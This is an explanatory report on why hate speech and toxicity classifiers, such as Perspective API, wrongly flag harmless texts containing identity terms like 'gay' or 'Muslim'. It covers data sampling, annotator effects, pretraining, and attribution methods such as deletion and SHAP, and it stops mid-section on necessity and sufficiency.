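# Words and names that drive hate speech classifiers, and the false positives they cause

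## What hate speech classifiers predict, and which words act as cues

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or a religion. Social media companies and news sites use classifiers to remove comments or to decide which ones a human moderator should see first. Researchers use them to count abuse across millions of posts, and developers of large language models use them to filter training data. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak load at 500 million requests a day.

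Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and much of what they learn concerns single words. A cue is a word or name whose presence changes a classifier's score. Slurs are cues, but "Muslim" and "gay" often are too, and these cause errors. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussion comments gave unreasonably high scores to the sentence "I am a gay man".

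### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group defined by traits such as race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. It need not contain slurs or swear words. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) cites a tweet saying that anyone who is not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has "no right to be alive in the US".

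Offensive language is rude, insulting or profane text, whether or not it targets a group. "This fucking bus is late again" qualifies, although it insults no one. Several large datasets label comments as toxic if they are rude or disrespectful and likely to make someone leave a discussion. "Nobody here cares what you think, so stop posting" is toxic, even though it contains no swear words and mentions no group. Hate speech is usually also toxic, but most toxic comments are not hate speech.

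The definition of hate speech covers only certain groups. OpenAI's moderation service has separate categories for hate and harassment, and hateful remarks about chess players count as harassment. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, count abuse of political groups as non-hateful. By that definition, an insult to all Conservatives is offensive and probably toxic, but not hate speech.

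*Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web* (Balayn, Yang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 219 computer science papers and found that publications often use the wrong term for the language they study. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses "hate speech" and "toxic language" interchangeably, while acknowledging that the definitions do not quite match. The choice of labels greatly changes how many tweets are counted. Zhou and colleagues merged the "hateful" and "abusive" labels in a widely used collection of tweets and obtained about 32,000 toxic tweets out of 86,000, or 37%. Ramponi and Tonelli kept only the "hateful" label from the same collection and obtained 3,937 out of 74,491, or about 5%.

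A word can therefore be good evidence for one label, such as offensive language, and poor evidence for another, such as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and paid workers to label some 25,000 tweets containing those words. By majority vote, the workers labelled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, 76% offensive and about 17% neither.

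The n-word ending in "-er" generally appeared in tweets labelled as hate speech, while the form ending in "-a" appeared in both hateful and merely offensive tweets, often in everyday talk or quoted rap lyrics. Part of this pattern comes from the labellers. Davidson and colleagues observed that the labellers tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as only offensive, so a classifier trained on their judgements learns that distinction.

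### From a sentence to a flag

The simplest classifiers make the path from text to decision easy to follow. A program of this type splits "I am a gay man" into words and looks up a weight for each, a number that it learned from labelled examples. It adds the weights to a starting value to get a sum, z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

As an invented example, suppose the starting value is −2.2, "gay" has a weight of 3.2, "man" has a weight of 0.1, and the other words have a weight of zero. Then z is 1.1 and the score is 0.75. Replacing only "gay" with "tall", which also has a weight of zero, lowers z to −2.1 and the score to 0.11.

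Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and the program flags every text that scores above it. It flags the sentence about the gay man at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. The website then decides whether to delete a flagged comment, hold it for review or only log it. OpenAI returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each category of harm, and a score for each category. It advises developers to use the scores as inputs to their own policy rather than to block text automatically.

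According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's scores correspond neither to how severe a comment is nor to how far annotators agree about it, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three in four readers would object to the text. They also report that researchers have often used an ad hoc threshold, such as 0.7, to decide which comments count as flagged, frequently without reporting it. Two studies of Perspective can therefore disagree about how much it flags only because they used different thresholds.

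A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A false negative is a hateful or offensive text that it fails to flag. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, calls these errors over-moderation and under-moderation. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones as hate speech, and it missed almost 40% of the real hate speech, including the tweet about Anglo-Saxon Protestants.

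Whether a flag is an error depends on which label the classifier is meant to predict. Flagging the late-bus example is correct for a detector of offensive language but a false positive for a detector of hate speech.

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false positives, because harmful posts are rare. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets. By that estimate, at most 3,000 of every 100,000 tweets are harmful. A classifier with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag at least 4,850 of the harmless ones, which is more than the total number of harmful tweets.

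### Kinds of classifier, and which services still run

Word-count models work much like the example above. Davidson and colleagues used one, a logistic regression that also counted two-word and three-word sequences. Such a model captures only limited context because its input includes little about a sentence beyond which short sequences occur in it.

Fine-tuned language models start from a neural network, such as Google's BERT, that has already learned patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then train it further on labelled posts. BERT processes each word in the context of the words around it, which helps, but the model can still rely on individual words as cues. Ramponi and Tonelli show a BERT classifier wrongly flagging as hateful both "what have jews done to you?" and a retweet whose author was only "mad at this". They attribute the first error to the word "jews" and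 the second to "RT", the abbreviation for a retweet.

A moderation API is a way to deliver a classifier, not another type of classifier. The customer sends text to a company and receives flags or scores, usually without learning much about the model that produced them. Hartmann and colleagues audited five services and could list a model type only for Amazon's, which uses BERT-based models.

The newest approach is to prompt a large language model with the user's own definition of a violation and ask whether a text meets it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models made for this purpose. Since the definition is part of the input, two users of the same model may be detecting different things. Hartmann and colleagues object that people track versions of their prompts no more carefully than companies tracked versions of their models.

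All five services in the 2025 audit still appear to be running in early December 2026, but two will shut down soon. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets Perspective API's last day at December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help to customers who need to move. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on March 15, 2027, to replace it with Azure AI Content Safety. OpenAI's moderation endpoint remains free to use. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes a service that gives separate scores for toxic, derogatory, insulting and profane text. Amazon still offers toxicity detection through AWS's *DetectToxicContent*, which is part of Amazon Comprehend; the closures in AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* affect three other features. Researchers who want to run a model on their own machines often choose Detoxify, an open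 classifier trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### Sorting the cues

Cues fall roughly into slurs, swear words, identity terms (words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "women"), names of people and political movements, place names, and words associated with a topic. Two published schemes classify some of these cues.

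Zhou and colleagues divided a list of trigger words by hand into three groups. Non-offensive minority identity mentions are descriptive words such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim". Possibly offensive minority identity mentions are slurs and objectifying outdated terms, including reclaimed slurs, which members of the group use without hostility. Possibly offensive non-identity mentions are swear words and other profanities. The correlation between the presence of such a word and the toxic label was 0.04 for the descriptive identity words, 0.26 for the possibly offensive identity words and 0.67 for the swear words, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect match.

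False positive rates follow a different order. A standard classifier, fine-tuned from the language model RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless tweets with descriptive identity words, 65% of those with swear words and 86% of those with possibly offensive identity words. The last figure is less reliable because, judging from the percentages Zhou and colleagues report, that group contained only about 14 harmless tweets. Nearly all the other tweets in the group were labeled toxic.

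This scheme has no category for a name like "Trump" or a word like "football". Ramponi and Tonelli widened it, using "artifact" for any word, or fragment of a word, that is strongly associated with the hateful label in a dataset. Authentic artifacts may carry real information about hate, so they should be useful on other websites too. Spurious artifacts occur with the label only by coincidence, and correspond to this report's spurious cues. Ramponi and Tonelli divided each type by whether the word relates to a minority identity, which gives four categories. They ranked words by their association with hate on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and two annotators sorted the top 200 into these categories.

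| Kind of cue | Examples | Zhou and colleagues | Ramponi and Tonelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs, including reclaimed ones | racial and anti-gay slurs | possibly offensive identity mention | authentic, identity-related |
| Swear words | "fuck", "shit" | possibly offensive non-identity mention | authentic, not identity-related |
| Identity terms | "gay", "Muslim", "women" | non-offensive identity mention | spurious, identity-related |
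| Personal and political names | "Trump" | no group | spurious, not identity-related |
| Place names | "Chicago" | no group | none listed; by definition spurious, not identity-related |
| Topic words | "football", "streets" | no group | spurious, not identity-related |

Nationalities sit awkwardly between the rows. "Nigeria" is a place, but Ramponi and Tonelli list "nigerian" among the identity-related words.

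Both schemes depend on judgment. Zhou and colleagues call their grouping subjective. Ramponi and Tonelli's two annotators reached an agreement of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 0.83, and some of the remaining disagreements were about what the words mean.

Researchers categorize "queer" in different ways. Zhou and colleagues list it as a possibly offensive identity mention because it is a reclaimed slur. Ramponi and Tonelli count reclaimed slurs as authentic artifacts, which would make "queer" legitimate evidence of hate, yet they treat "LGBT" as spurious, although many people now use the two words in much the same way. Dixon and colleagues list "queer" as a common identity term. In their Wikipedia data, it occurred in 0.30% of toxic comments and 0.06% of all comments, so it was associated with toxicity there. But Davidson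 and colleagues' classifier misclassified a tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor in a major film. Because the word has both hateful and harmless uses, a list that puts it in only one category will be wrong about some of them.

The political nickname "Crooked Hillary", Donald Trump's name for Hillary Clinton, is hard to classify as a cue. It contains no profanity and no identity term, so it falls outside all three of Zhou and colleagues' groups. Ramponi and Tonelli's scheme would split it, because "Hillary" belongs with "Trump" among the spurious artifacts, while "crooked" is closer to "idiots", which they count as authentic. Whether the nickname is a good cue depends more on the label being predicted than on either scheme. People mostly use it to insult, except when a news report quotes it, so it is fair evidence of offensive language but poor evidence of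 hate speech, because its target is one politician and not a protected group.

### Identity term bias

Dixon and colleagues say a model has identity term bias when it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. A classifier that flags 2% of harmless comments containing "straight" and 20% of those containing "gay" has this bias, however accurate it is overall. Garg and colleagues, however, use "identity terms" to mean negative phrases about a group, including slurs. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that the company's current moderation model may also be biased towards certain demographic attributes.

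A classifier can reasonably rely on cue words. Dixon and colleagues point out that every toxicity classifier is meant to be biased in one respect, because its purpose is to score toxic comments higher than others, and words are most of the evidence it has. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to depend less on swear words, its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Group names are useful cues too, since a classifier that ignored the word "women" could not tell "I hate all women" from "I hate all Mondays". A cue becomes a problem when it outweighs everything else in the sentence, as "gay" does in "I am a gay man". Whether anyone is then treated unfairly depends partly on what the website does with the score.

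## How word frequencies in training data become high scores

Early toxicity classifiers gave "I am a gay man" a high score because "gay" was much more common in the toxic comments they learned from than in the harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues compared how often each of 51 identity terms occurred in toxic Wikipedia comments and in all comments. "Gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Figures like these are enough to calculate how strongly a simple classifier would associate a word with toxicity.

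### From frequencies to a weight

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment is toxic if it contains a particular word:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

Here P(word | toxic) is the share of toxic comments that contain the word, P(word) is the share of all comments that contain it, and P(toxic) is the share of comments that are toxic. Dixon and colleagues give the last figure only for their test set, where it is 9.6%. Since the test comments came from the same collection as the training comments, 9.6% is a reasonable approximation for both. For "gay", the result is:

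0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576

About 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the average. If a classifier had only that word to go on, the best score it could give a comment would be 0.58.

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods of text classification, turns the same frequencies into weights. It treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. A word's weight is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the share of toxic comments containing the word divided by the share of non-toxic comments containing it. For "gay", the toxic share is 3% and the non-toxic share is (0.005 − 0.00288) / 0.904, or about 0.23%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 12.8, and the weight is 2.55.

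The starting value is the logarithm of the odds that any comment is toxic, ln(0.096 / 0.904), or −2.24. Adding the weight of "gay" gives a z of 0.31, which the formula converts to a score of 0.58 again. If the other four words in "I am a gay man" have a weight of zero, that is the score of the whole sentence. If "tall" also has a weight of zero, "I am a tall man" would score 0.096.

The same calculation gives very different results for other words in Dixon and colleagues' table:

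| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | P(toxic \| word) | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | 12.8 | 2.55 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | 0.31 | −1.17 |

These results are approximate because every frequency in the original table has only one significant digit. A printed 0.10% could stand for anything from 0.095% to almost 0.15%. Given this rounding, the probability for "gay" is between 44% and 75%, far above the average of 9.6%. For "muslim" it is about 10% to 25%, so the association could be substantial or close to nothing. For "atheist" it is 5% to 10%, which rules out any notable association with toxicity.

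By these frequencies, "bisexual" should lower a comment's score. Yet it comes second in Dixon and colleagues' chart of false positive rates, which appears to run from highest to lowest, after "queer" and ahead of "gay". The frequencies imply that only about 40 of the 127,820 training comments contained "bisexual", and perhaps one of those was toxic. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses often end up with similar numbers. The network may therefore have applied to "bisexual" what it learned from "gay", with too few harmless examples to correct the mistake.

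### Why models that read context still learn the shortcut

Dixon and colleagues used convolutional neural networks, which look at short runs of neighbouring words and can distinguish "I am a gay man" from an insult. Their networks did not do so, which they attribute to a shortage of data that leaves a network with "no error signal" that would require it to make the distinction.

During training, a program scores a comment, compares the score with the human label and adjusts the network to reduce the error. With the usual measure of error, a score of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 if the comment is labeled toxic and 2.30 if it is labeled harmless. Only harmless comments containing "gay" can therefore train the network not to give a high score for the word alone. The frequencies above imply that there were roughly 270 such comments, or about one in every 470 training comments.

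The network could also get many of those 270 right by recognizing other words typical of harmless Wikipedia comments, without learning how people use the word itself. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) sorted Wikipedia comments into topics. One topic, whose top words included "page", "edit" and "article", covered 6.3% of all comments but only 3% of the toxic ones. Another, about reliable sources, covered 5.9% of all comments and also 3% of the toxic ones.

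A comment about whether an article should describe an actor as gay probably contains several of these words. A network can learn that "gay" raises the score and "article" lowers it, which is enough to score most training comments correctly. But "I am a gay man" has no word like "article" to lower the score, so it can get a high one.

The length of a comment also affects its score. Toxic comments in the Wikipedia data tend to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found that their networks were sensitive to length. For this reason, when they later added harmless examples to balance the data, they matched them by length. A five-word sentence therefore tends to score higher than a longer one, apart from any effect of the words in it. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of very short comments are toxic and that the likelihood ratio for "gay" is the same among them. The probability that a very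 short comment containing "gay" is toxic is then 76% rather than 58%, which passes the common threshold of 0.7.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, trained a newer type of model on the same Wikipedia comments and also found that longer comments were less likely to be wrongly flagged. In a template sentence like "I am gay", both the word "gay" and the short length make a wrongful flag more likely, so false positive rates from template tests may overstate the rate for ordinary comments, which are mostly longer. Comparing "I am gay" with "I am straight" is still fair because the two are equally short.

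### Ranking words by their association with a label

Researchers who want to find the cues in a dataset often rank its words by pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

The fraction simplifies to P(word | label) / P(word), which for "gay" and the toxic label is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. The PMI is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. It is 0.69 for "Muslim", −0.11 for "atheist", and zero for any word unrelated to the label. Unlike the naive Bayes weight, PMI does not depend on the overall share of toxic comments, so the approximation of 9.6% does not affect it.

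PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a misspelling occurs once in the dataset, in a toxic comment, the fraction is 1 / 0.096, or 10.4. The misspelling ranks above "gay", although a classifier can learn almost nothing from it. *Competency Problems* (2021) points out that a strict ranking would return words that occur only once, and that earlier researchers dealt with this by choosing arbitrary cutoffs. It proposes a statistical test that accounts for both how often a word occurs and how strongly it is associated with one label. Ramponi and Tonelli, who used PMI to choose the 200 words their annotators sorted, gave extra weight to the strongest associations and set all negative values to zero.

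PMI is calculated from the dataset alone. A classifier could use words with a high PMI as shortcuts, but a particular model may not use all of them.

### How collecting the data creates the imbalance

Few posts are abusive, so a random sample contains few examples of abuse for a classifier to learn from. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that as few as 0.1% of tweets may be abusive. *HateDay* (2024), which sampled tweets at random from a single day, found only 31 hateful tweets in its Kenya sample and 430 in its India sample.

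Most dataset creators therefore look for posts in places where they expect abuse. Wiegand and colleagues compared six well-known datasets and found two approaches. In boosted random sampling, researchers add likely abuse to a random sample. For one large Wikipedia dataset, for example, they added comments by users who had been blocked for personal attacks. In what Wiegand and colleagues call biased sampling, researchers choose the topics themselves, by searching for particular words or by picking Facebook pages on subjects that attract abuse.

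The most widely used dataset of the second kind was a collection of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Many of the tweets were about women in sport, particularly whether women should be football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the collection's words by their PMI with abuse. The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and "sport" came eighth. In a Twitter dataset made by boosted random sampling, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults.

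To test how such words affect a classifier, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although no more than 5% were. Even if 25 tweets were abusive and the classifier caught them all, it wrongly flagged 325 of the 475 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 68%.

The usual test would not have revealed this, because the test tweets normally come from the same collection as the training tweets. Tested that way, the classifier had an F1 of 80.5. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of abusive posts found, here averaged over the abusive and harmless classes. This was surprisingly high, given that fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained a word from a list of abusive terms. F1 fell to 74.7 when Wiegand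 and colleagues removed 25 topic words, and to 76.3 when they instead removed the 17 words that Waseem and Hovy had searched for. On two datasets with boosted random sampling, one from Wikipedia and one from Twitter, the original classifier scored only about 61. Classifiers trained on either dataset scored about 85 on the other.

Most of the racist and sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection also come from a few accounts. One wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can score well on this data by recognising those accounts' favourite subjects and phrases, which it then treats as signs of racism or sexism in anyone's writing.

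In another dataset, the words "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the best predictors of abuse, because antisemitic posts claimed that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of that dataset's 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, although only 14% of all its posts were abusive. In a Facebook dataset, common Arabic personal names such as "Nahid" correlated strongly with abuse. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) found that the words associated with hate against a group often relate to stereotypes, past oppression and current social movements. Harmless discussion of these subjects uses many of the same words.

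Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets that differed in both sampling method and source, so it is less clear how much of the problem comes from sampling alone. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) separated the two by drawing random samples and topic samples from the same dataset. Each sample had 20,000 posts, and the topic samples came from searches for words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic samples. On comments from news sites that used the Civil Comments platform, it was 33.7 and 28.9. (Sampling only posts that mentioned Trump raised the share of abusive posts from 9.3% to 13.6%.) Topic sampling lowered F1 on both sources, but the difference between the sources was larger.

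Razo and Kübler's results weaken the general claim about sampling more than the finding about football. They measured how accurate the classifiers were, not which harmless words the classifiers relied on. Their topic samples also came from broad collections, where a few accounts are unlikely to have written most of the abuse, as three did in the Waseem and Hovy tweets.

Identity terms remain among the cues even with better sampling. Ramponi and Tonelli chose four datasets whose creators had avoided searching by keyword or by user. The ten tokens (words or word fragments) most strongly associated with hate on each platform still included "gay" and "women" on Reddit, "muslim" and "jews" on Gab, and "black" and "jews" on Stormfront. On Twitter, the top ten included "people" and "RT". When the four rankings were combined, "RT" dropped out of the top ten, but "white", "black", "jews" and "women"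 remained. Hate speech usually names the group it attacks, so some of the association exists in hate speech generally, not only in the dataset.

The association between mentions of a group and toxicity varies by group. In the human-labelled part of the dataset from *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 47% of all examples were toxic, compared with 75% of examples about Black people and 33% of examples about Native Americans. A classifier trained on this data could learn to treat a mention of Black people as evidence of toxicity and a mention of Native Americans as weak evidence against it.

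Such differences can cause false negatives as well as false positives. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) tested a classifier that Zhou and colleagues had trained on tweets and tried to make less dependent on single words. It found 97% of the hateful examples about Muslims and 96% of those about Black people, but only 25% of those about women and 23% of those about disabled people. Jin and colleagues suspect that the training tweets contained too little about the last two groups, but they could not check because the dataset's creators did not report which groups the tweets were about.

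### What annotators add

The frequencies in a training set depend on people's labels, and people also react to single words. An annotator who sees "gay" in a short comment without the rest of the conversation may take it for an insult. Suppose annotators had wrongly labelled as toxic 50 of the roughly 270 harmless Wikipedia comments containing "gay". The share of comments with the word that were labelled toxic would have risen from 58% to about 65%. The classifier would be trained on those mistakes as correct answers, and any test that used labels from the same annotators would also count them as correct.

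In *Something Just Like TRuST*, annotators marked the part of each text that made it toxic, and the median length of the marked part was one word. The most common were slurs, swear words and insults such as "stupid" and "idiot", but the annotators also marked "black". Some one-word markings are reasonable, since a slur may be the only offensive thing in a sentence. But a classifier that learns from the "black" markings learns that the name of a group can be the toxic part.

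Annotators may also be more likely to label abuse as abuse when it contains an obvious word. Wiegand and colleagues found that about three quarters of the abusive posts in the two largest boosted random samples they examined contained a word from their list of abusive words. They suggest that explicit abuse may be more common on social media, or that annotators notice it more easily. If the second explanation is right, annotators have often labeled abuse without such words as harmless, which makes the words look like better evidence of abuse than they are.

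Annotators' beliefs can affect which posts they label toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2022 in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to overlook the toxicity of anti-Black posts but were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The choice of annotators can therefore lead a classifier to treat features of a dialect as signs of toxicity.

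### Cues inherited from pretraining

In a fine-tuned language model, a word can become a cue during pretraining on large amounts of web text or during fine-tuning on labelled comments. Steed and colleagues tried to determine which stage matters more.

Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used. Before fine-tuning, they measured what RoBERTa associated with each group by having it complete sentences such as "gay people are ..." and scoring how negative the completions were. They then compared the finished classifiers' false positive rates for each group with these scores and with the share of fine-tuning comments mentioning the group that were toxic.

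The fine-tuning data mattered more. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions of a group went with a 6.3% increase in the false positive rate. A large increase (one standard deviation) in the negativity of the completions went with an increase of only 3.7%. These are correlations, although Steed and colleagues controlled for how common each term was and how long the toxic comments mentioning it were.

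A second experiment showed that pretraining still has an effect. Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of the identity terms from the fine-tuning comments, so the model could no longer learn about those words directly from the labels. The pattern of false positives across the terms hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern. When they repeated the experiment with a version of RoBERTa that had not been pretrained, the correlation fell to 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

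The high correlation means that largely the same terms remained the worst affected, though their error rates may have fallen. Steed and colleagues also report that their model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. They suggest that RoBERTa had learned the word's use as an insult from the web. But the model without pretraining learned the same biases from even a few mentions of a term like "gay" in the fine-tuning comments.

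More recent evidence on pretraining mostly concerns how well models detect toxicity, not their false positives. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained versions of a small language model, Olmo-1B, on mixtures of ordinary text and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The larger the share of 4chan text, up to a quarter, the better the model recognised toxic statements in a standard test. This overall detection score cannot show whether the 4chan text also made the model more likely to wrongly flag mentions of the groups that 4chan users insult.

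Classifiers with different training data tend to share biases. Jin and colleagues compared two academic models, Perspective API and two sizes of Llama Guard 3. They filled 333 sentence templates with the names of seven groups and compared the scores within each template. All five models gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The larger Llama Guard model was less biased than the smaller one. The agreement suggests that the biases have a common source in online text, but the comparison cannot show whether the models learned them in pretraining or from labelled examples.

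Prompted language models offer a different kind of evidence because they can classify text without being fine-tuned on labelled comments. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of them on hateful templates, changing only the group named. The verdict changed in 10.5% of the templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax, although the MiniMax figure is not reliably different from zero. All four models classified about 95% or more of the full set of test sentences correctly, so a high overall score did not rule out a dependence on group names. The changed verdicts were missed hate, not false positives. These errors could come from pretraining or from the later training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

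## Measuring how much one word moves a prediction

Word frequencies in the training data show which cues a classifier could have learned, but researchers have to examine the classifier itself to find out which ones it uses. If they have its weights and the model is simple enough, they can look up the effect of each word. If they can only send it texts, as customers of a moderation API do, they change a word and compare the predictions.

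### Coefficients of a linear model

A logistic regression, like the one in the first worked example, computes z by adding the weights (also called coefficients) of a text's words to a starting value. "Gay" had a coefficient of 3.2, so it adds 3.2 to z in every text that contains it and multiplies the odds of the toxic label by e^3.2, or about 25.

How much a word changes the final score depends on the rest of the text. Adding "gay" to "I am a man" raises the score from 0.11 to 0.75. Adding it to a comment with a z of 3 raises the score only from 0.95 to 0.998. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar ceiling effect in commercial services, where swapping group names generally changed the scores of harmless texts more than those of hateful ones.

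In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They picked 25 words that name groups, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", from those with the largest coefficients. They collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words and assumed that none were hateful. The logistic regression flagged 24% of the articles, and a BERT classifier trained on the same posts flagged 22%. When they deleted the 25 words from the training and test texts, both figures fell to about 10%. The words picked using the logistic regression's coefficients had therefore misled BERT too.

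Coefficients are hard to interpret when words occur together. If "gay" and "pride" always appeared in the same training comments, coefficients of 3.2 and 0 would fit the data as well as 1.6 and 1.6. A coefficient is also the same in every context, and a neural network has no single coefficient for a word.

### Deletion and Shapley values

Deletion, also called occlusion, works on any classifier that returns a score. The researcher removes a word, or replaces it with a blank, and records the change:

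importance = f(text) − f(text without the word)

If "I am a gay man" scores 0.75 and "I am a man" scores 0.11, the importance of "gay" is 0.64. This takes only one extra query per word.

Measuring a word's effect by deleting it can mislead when words interact. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a film review containing "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the review less negative, so "interesting" is scored as a negative word.

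Deleting one word at a time can also miss cues that duplicate each other. Suppose a comment with two slurs scores 0.99. Removing either slur lowers the score to 0.97, but removing both lowers it to 0.10. Deletion gives each slur an importance of only 0.02, although together they account for 0.89 of the score.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging a word's effect over every possible combination of the other words. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, applies them to classifiers:

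φ(word) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and the word) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in it, and n is the number of words in the text. The fraction weights each set so that the result is the average over all orders of adding the words.

With the rest of the comment held fixed, the two slurs can be added in only two orders. In either order, the first slur raises the score from 0.10 to 0.97, and the second raises it from 0.97 to 0.99. Each slur's Shapley value is the average of those two increases, 0.87 and 0.02, which is 0.445. The two values add up to 0.89, the difference between 0.99 and 0.10. Lundberg and Lee showed that, given two other reasonable requirements, Shapley values are the only way to divide a score among words so that the parts always add up.

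The number of combinations doubles with each word, and a 20-word comment has more than a million. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample, which still takes many queries. Hartmann and colleagues ran SHAP on five commercial services in July and August 2024, using only texts from two datasets that the services had misclassified. This took more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective API and Microsoft's service. The words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on one dataset included "gay", "muslim" and "chinese". Because the analysis covered only errors, it cannot show how often the same words contributed to correct classifications.

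Researchers can also use such values to measure bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) measures how much a classifier relies on the identity terms in a text by taking the value furthest from zero among them. It excludes slurs, since a slur can be fair evidence of toxicity.

### Averaging over contexts

Deletion and SHAP explain a word's effect in one particular text. Sampling and Occlusion, which Jin and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper, estimates its effect more generally. A language model writes new words around the word of interest, and the program deletes that word from each version:

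φ(word) = average over contexts of [ s(context with the word) − s(context with a blank) ]

Here, s is the classifier's output before conversion to a score between 0 and 1, like z in the linear model. In "The film is very interesting", the program might replace the words next to "very" several times and average the effect of removing "very" across these versions. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples, each replacing the ten nearest words.

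One test of Sampling and Occlusion compared its results with the coefficients of a linear model trained on the same data. For a BERT classifier of film reviews, the correlation was 0.63, against 0.22 for deletion. On a task about relations between people and organisations, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.76. The comparison somewhat favours Sampling and Occlusion, because a linear coefficient also ignores context.

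Kennedy and colleagues applied the method to their BERT classifier and averaged the results for each word. Some of the 20 words that pushed predictions most strongly towards the hateful label were slurs, but the list also included "mosques", "jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim". It even included "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which start with the same two letters as the n-word. BERT splits rare words into fragments, so the classifier may have learned to react to a fragment.

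Averaging a word's effect over invented contexts is useful for finding such general cues. It is less useful to a moderator who wants to know why the classifier flagged a particular comment, since the word may have an unusual effect in that comment.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A single importance score can hide an important difference. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a flag, but it should not be enough by itself. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, therefore give each word two scores:

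necessity = P(replacing the word removes the flag | the text contains the word and has a flag)

sufficiency = P(inserting the word causes a flag | the text lacks the word and has no flag)

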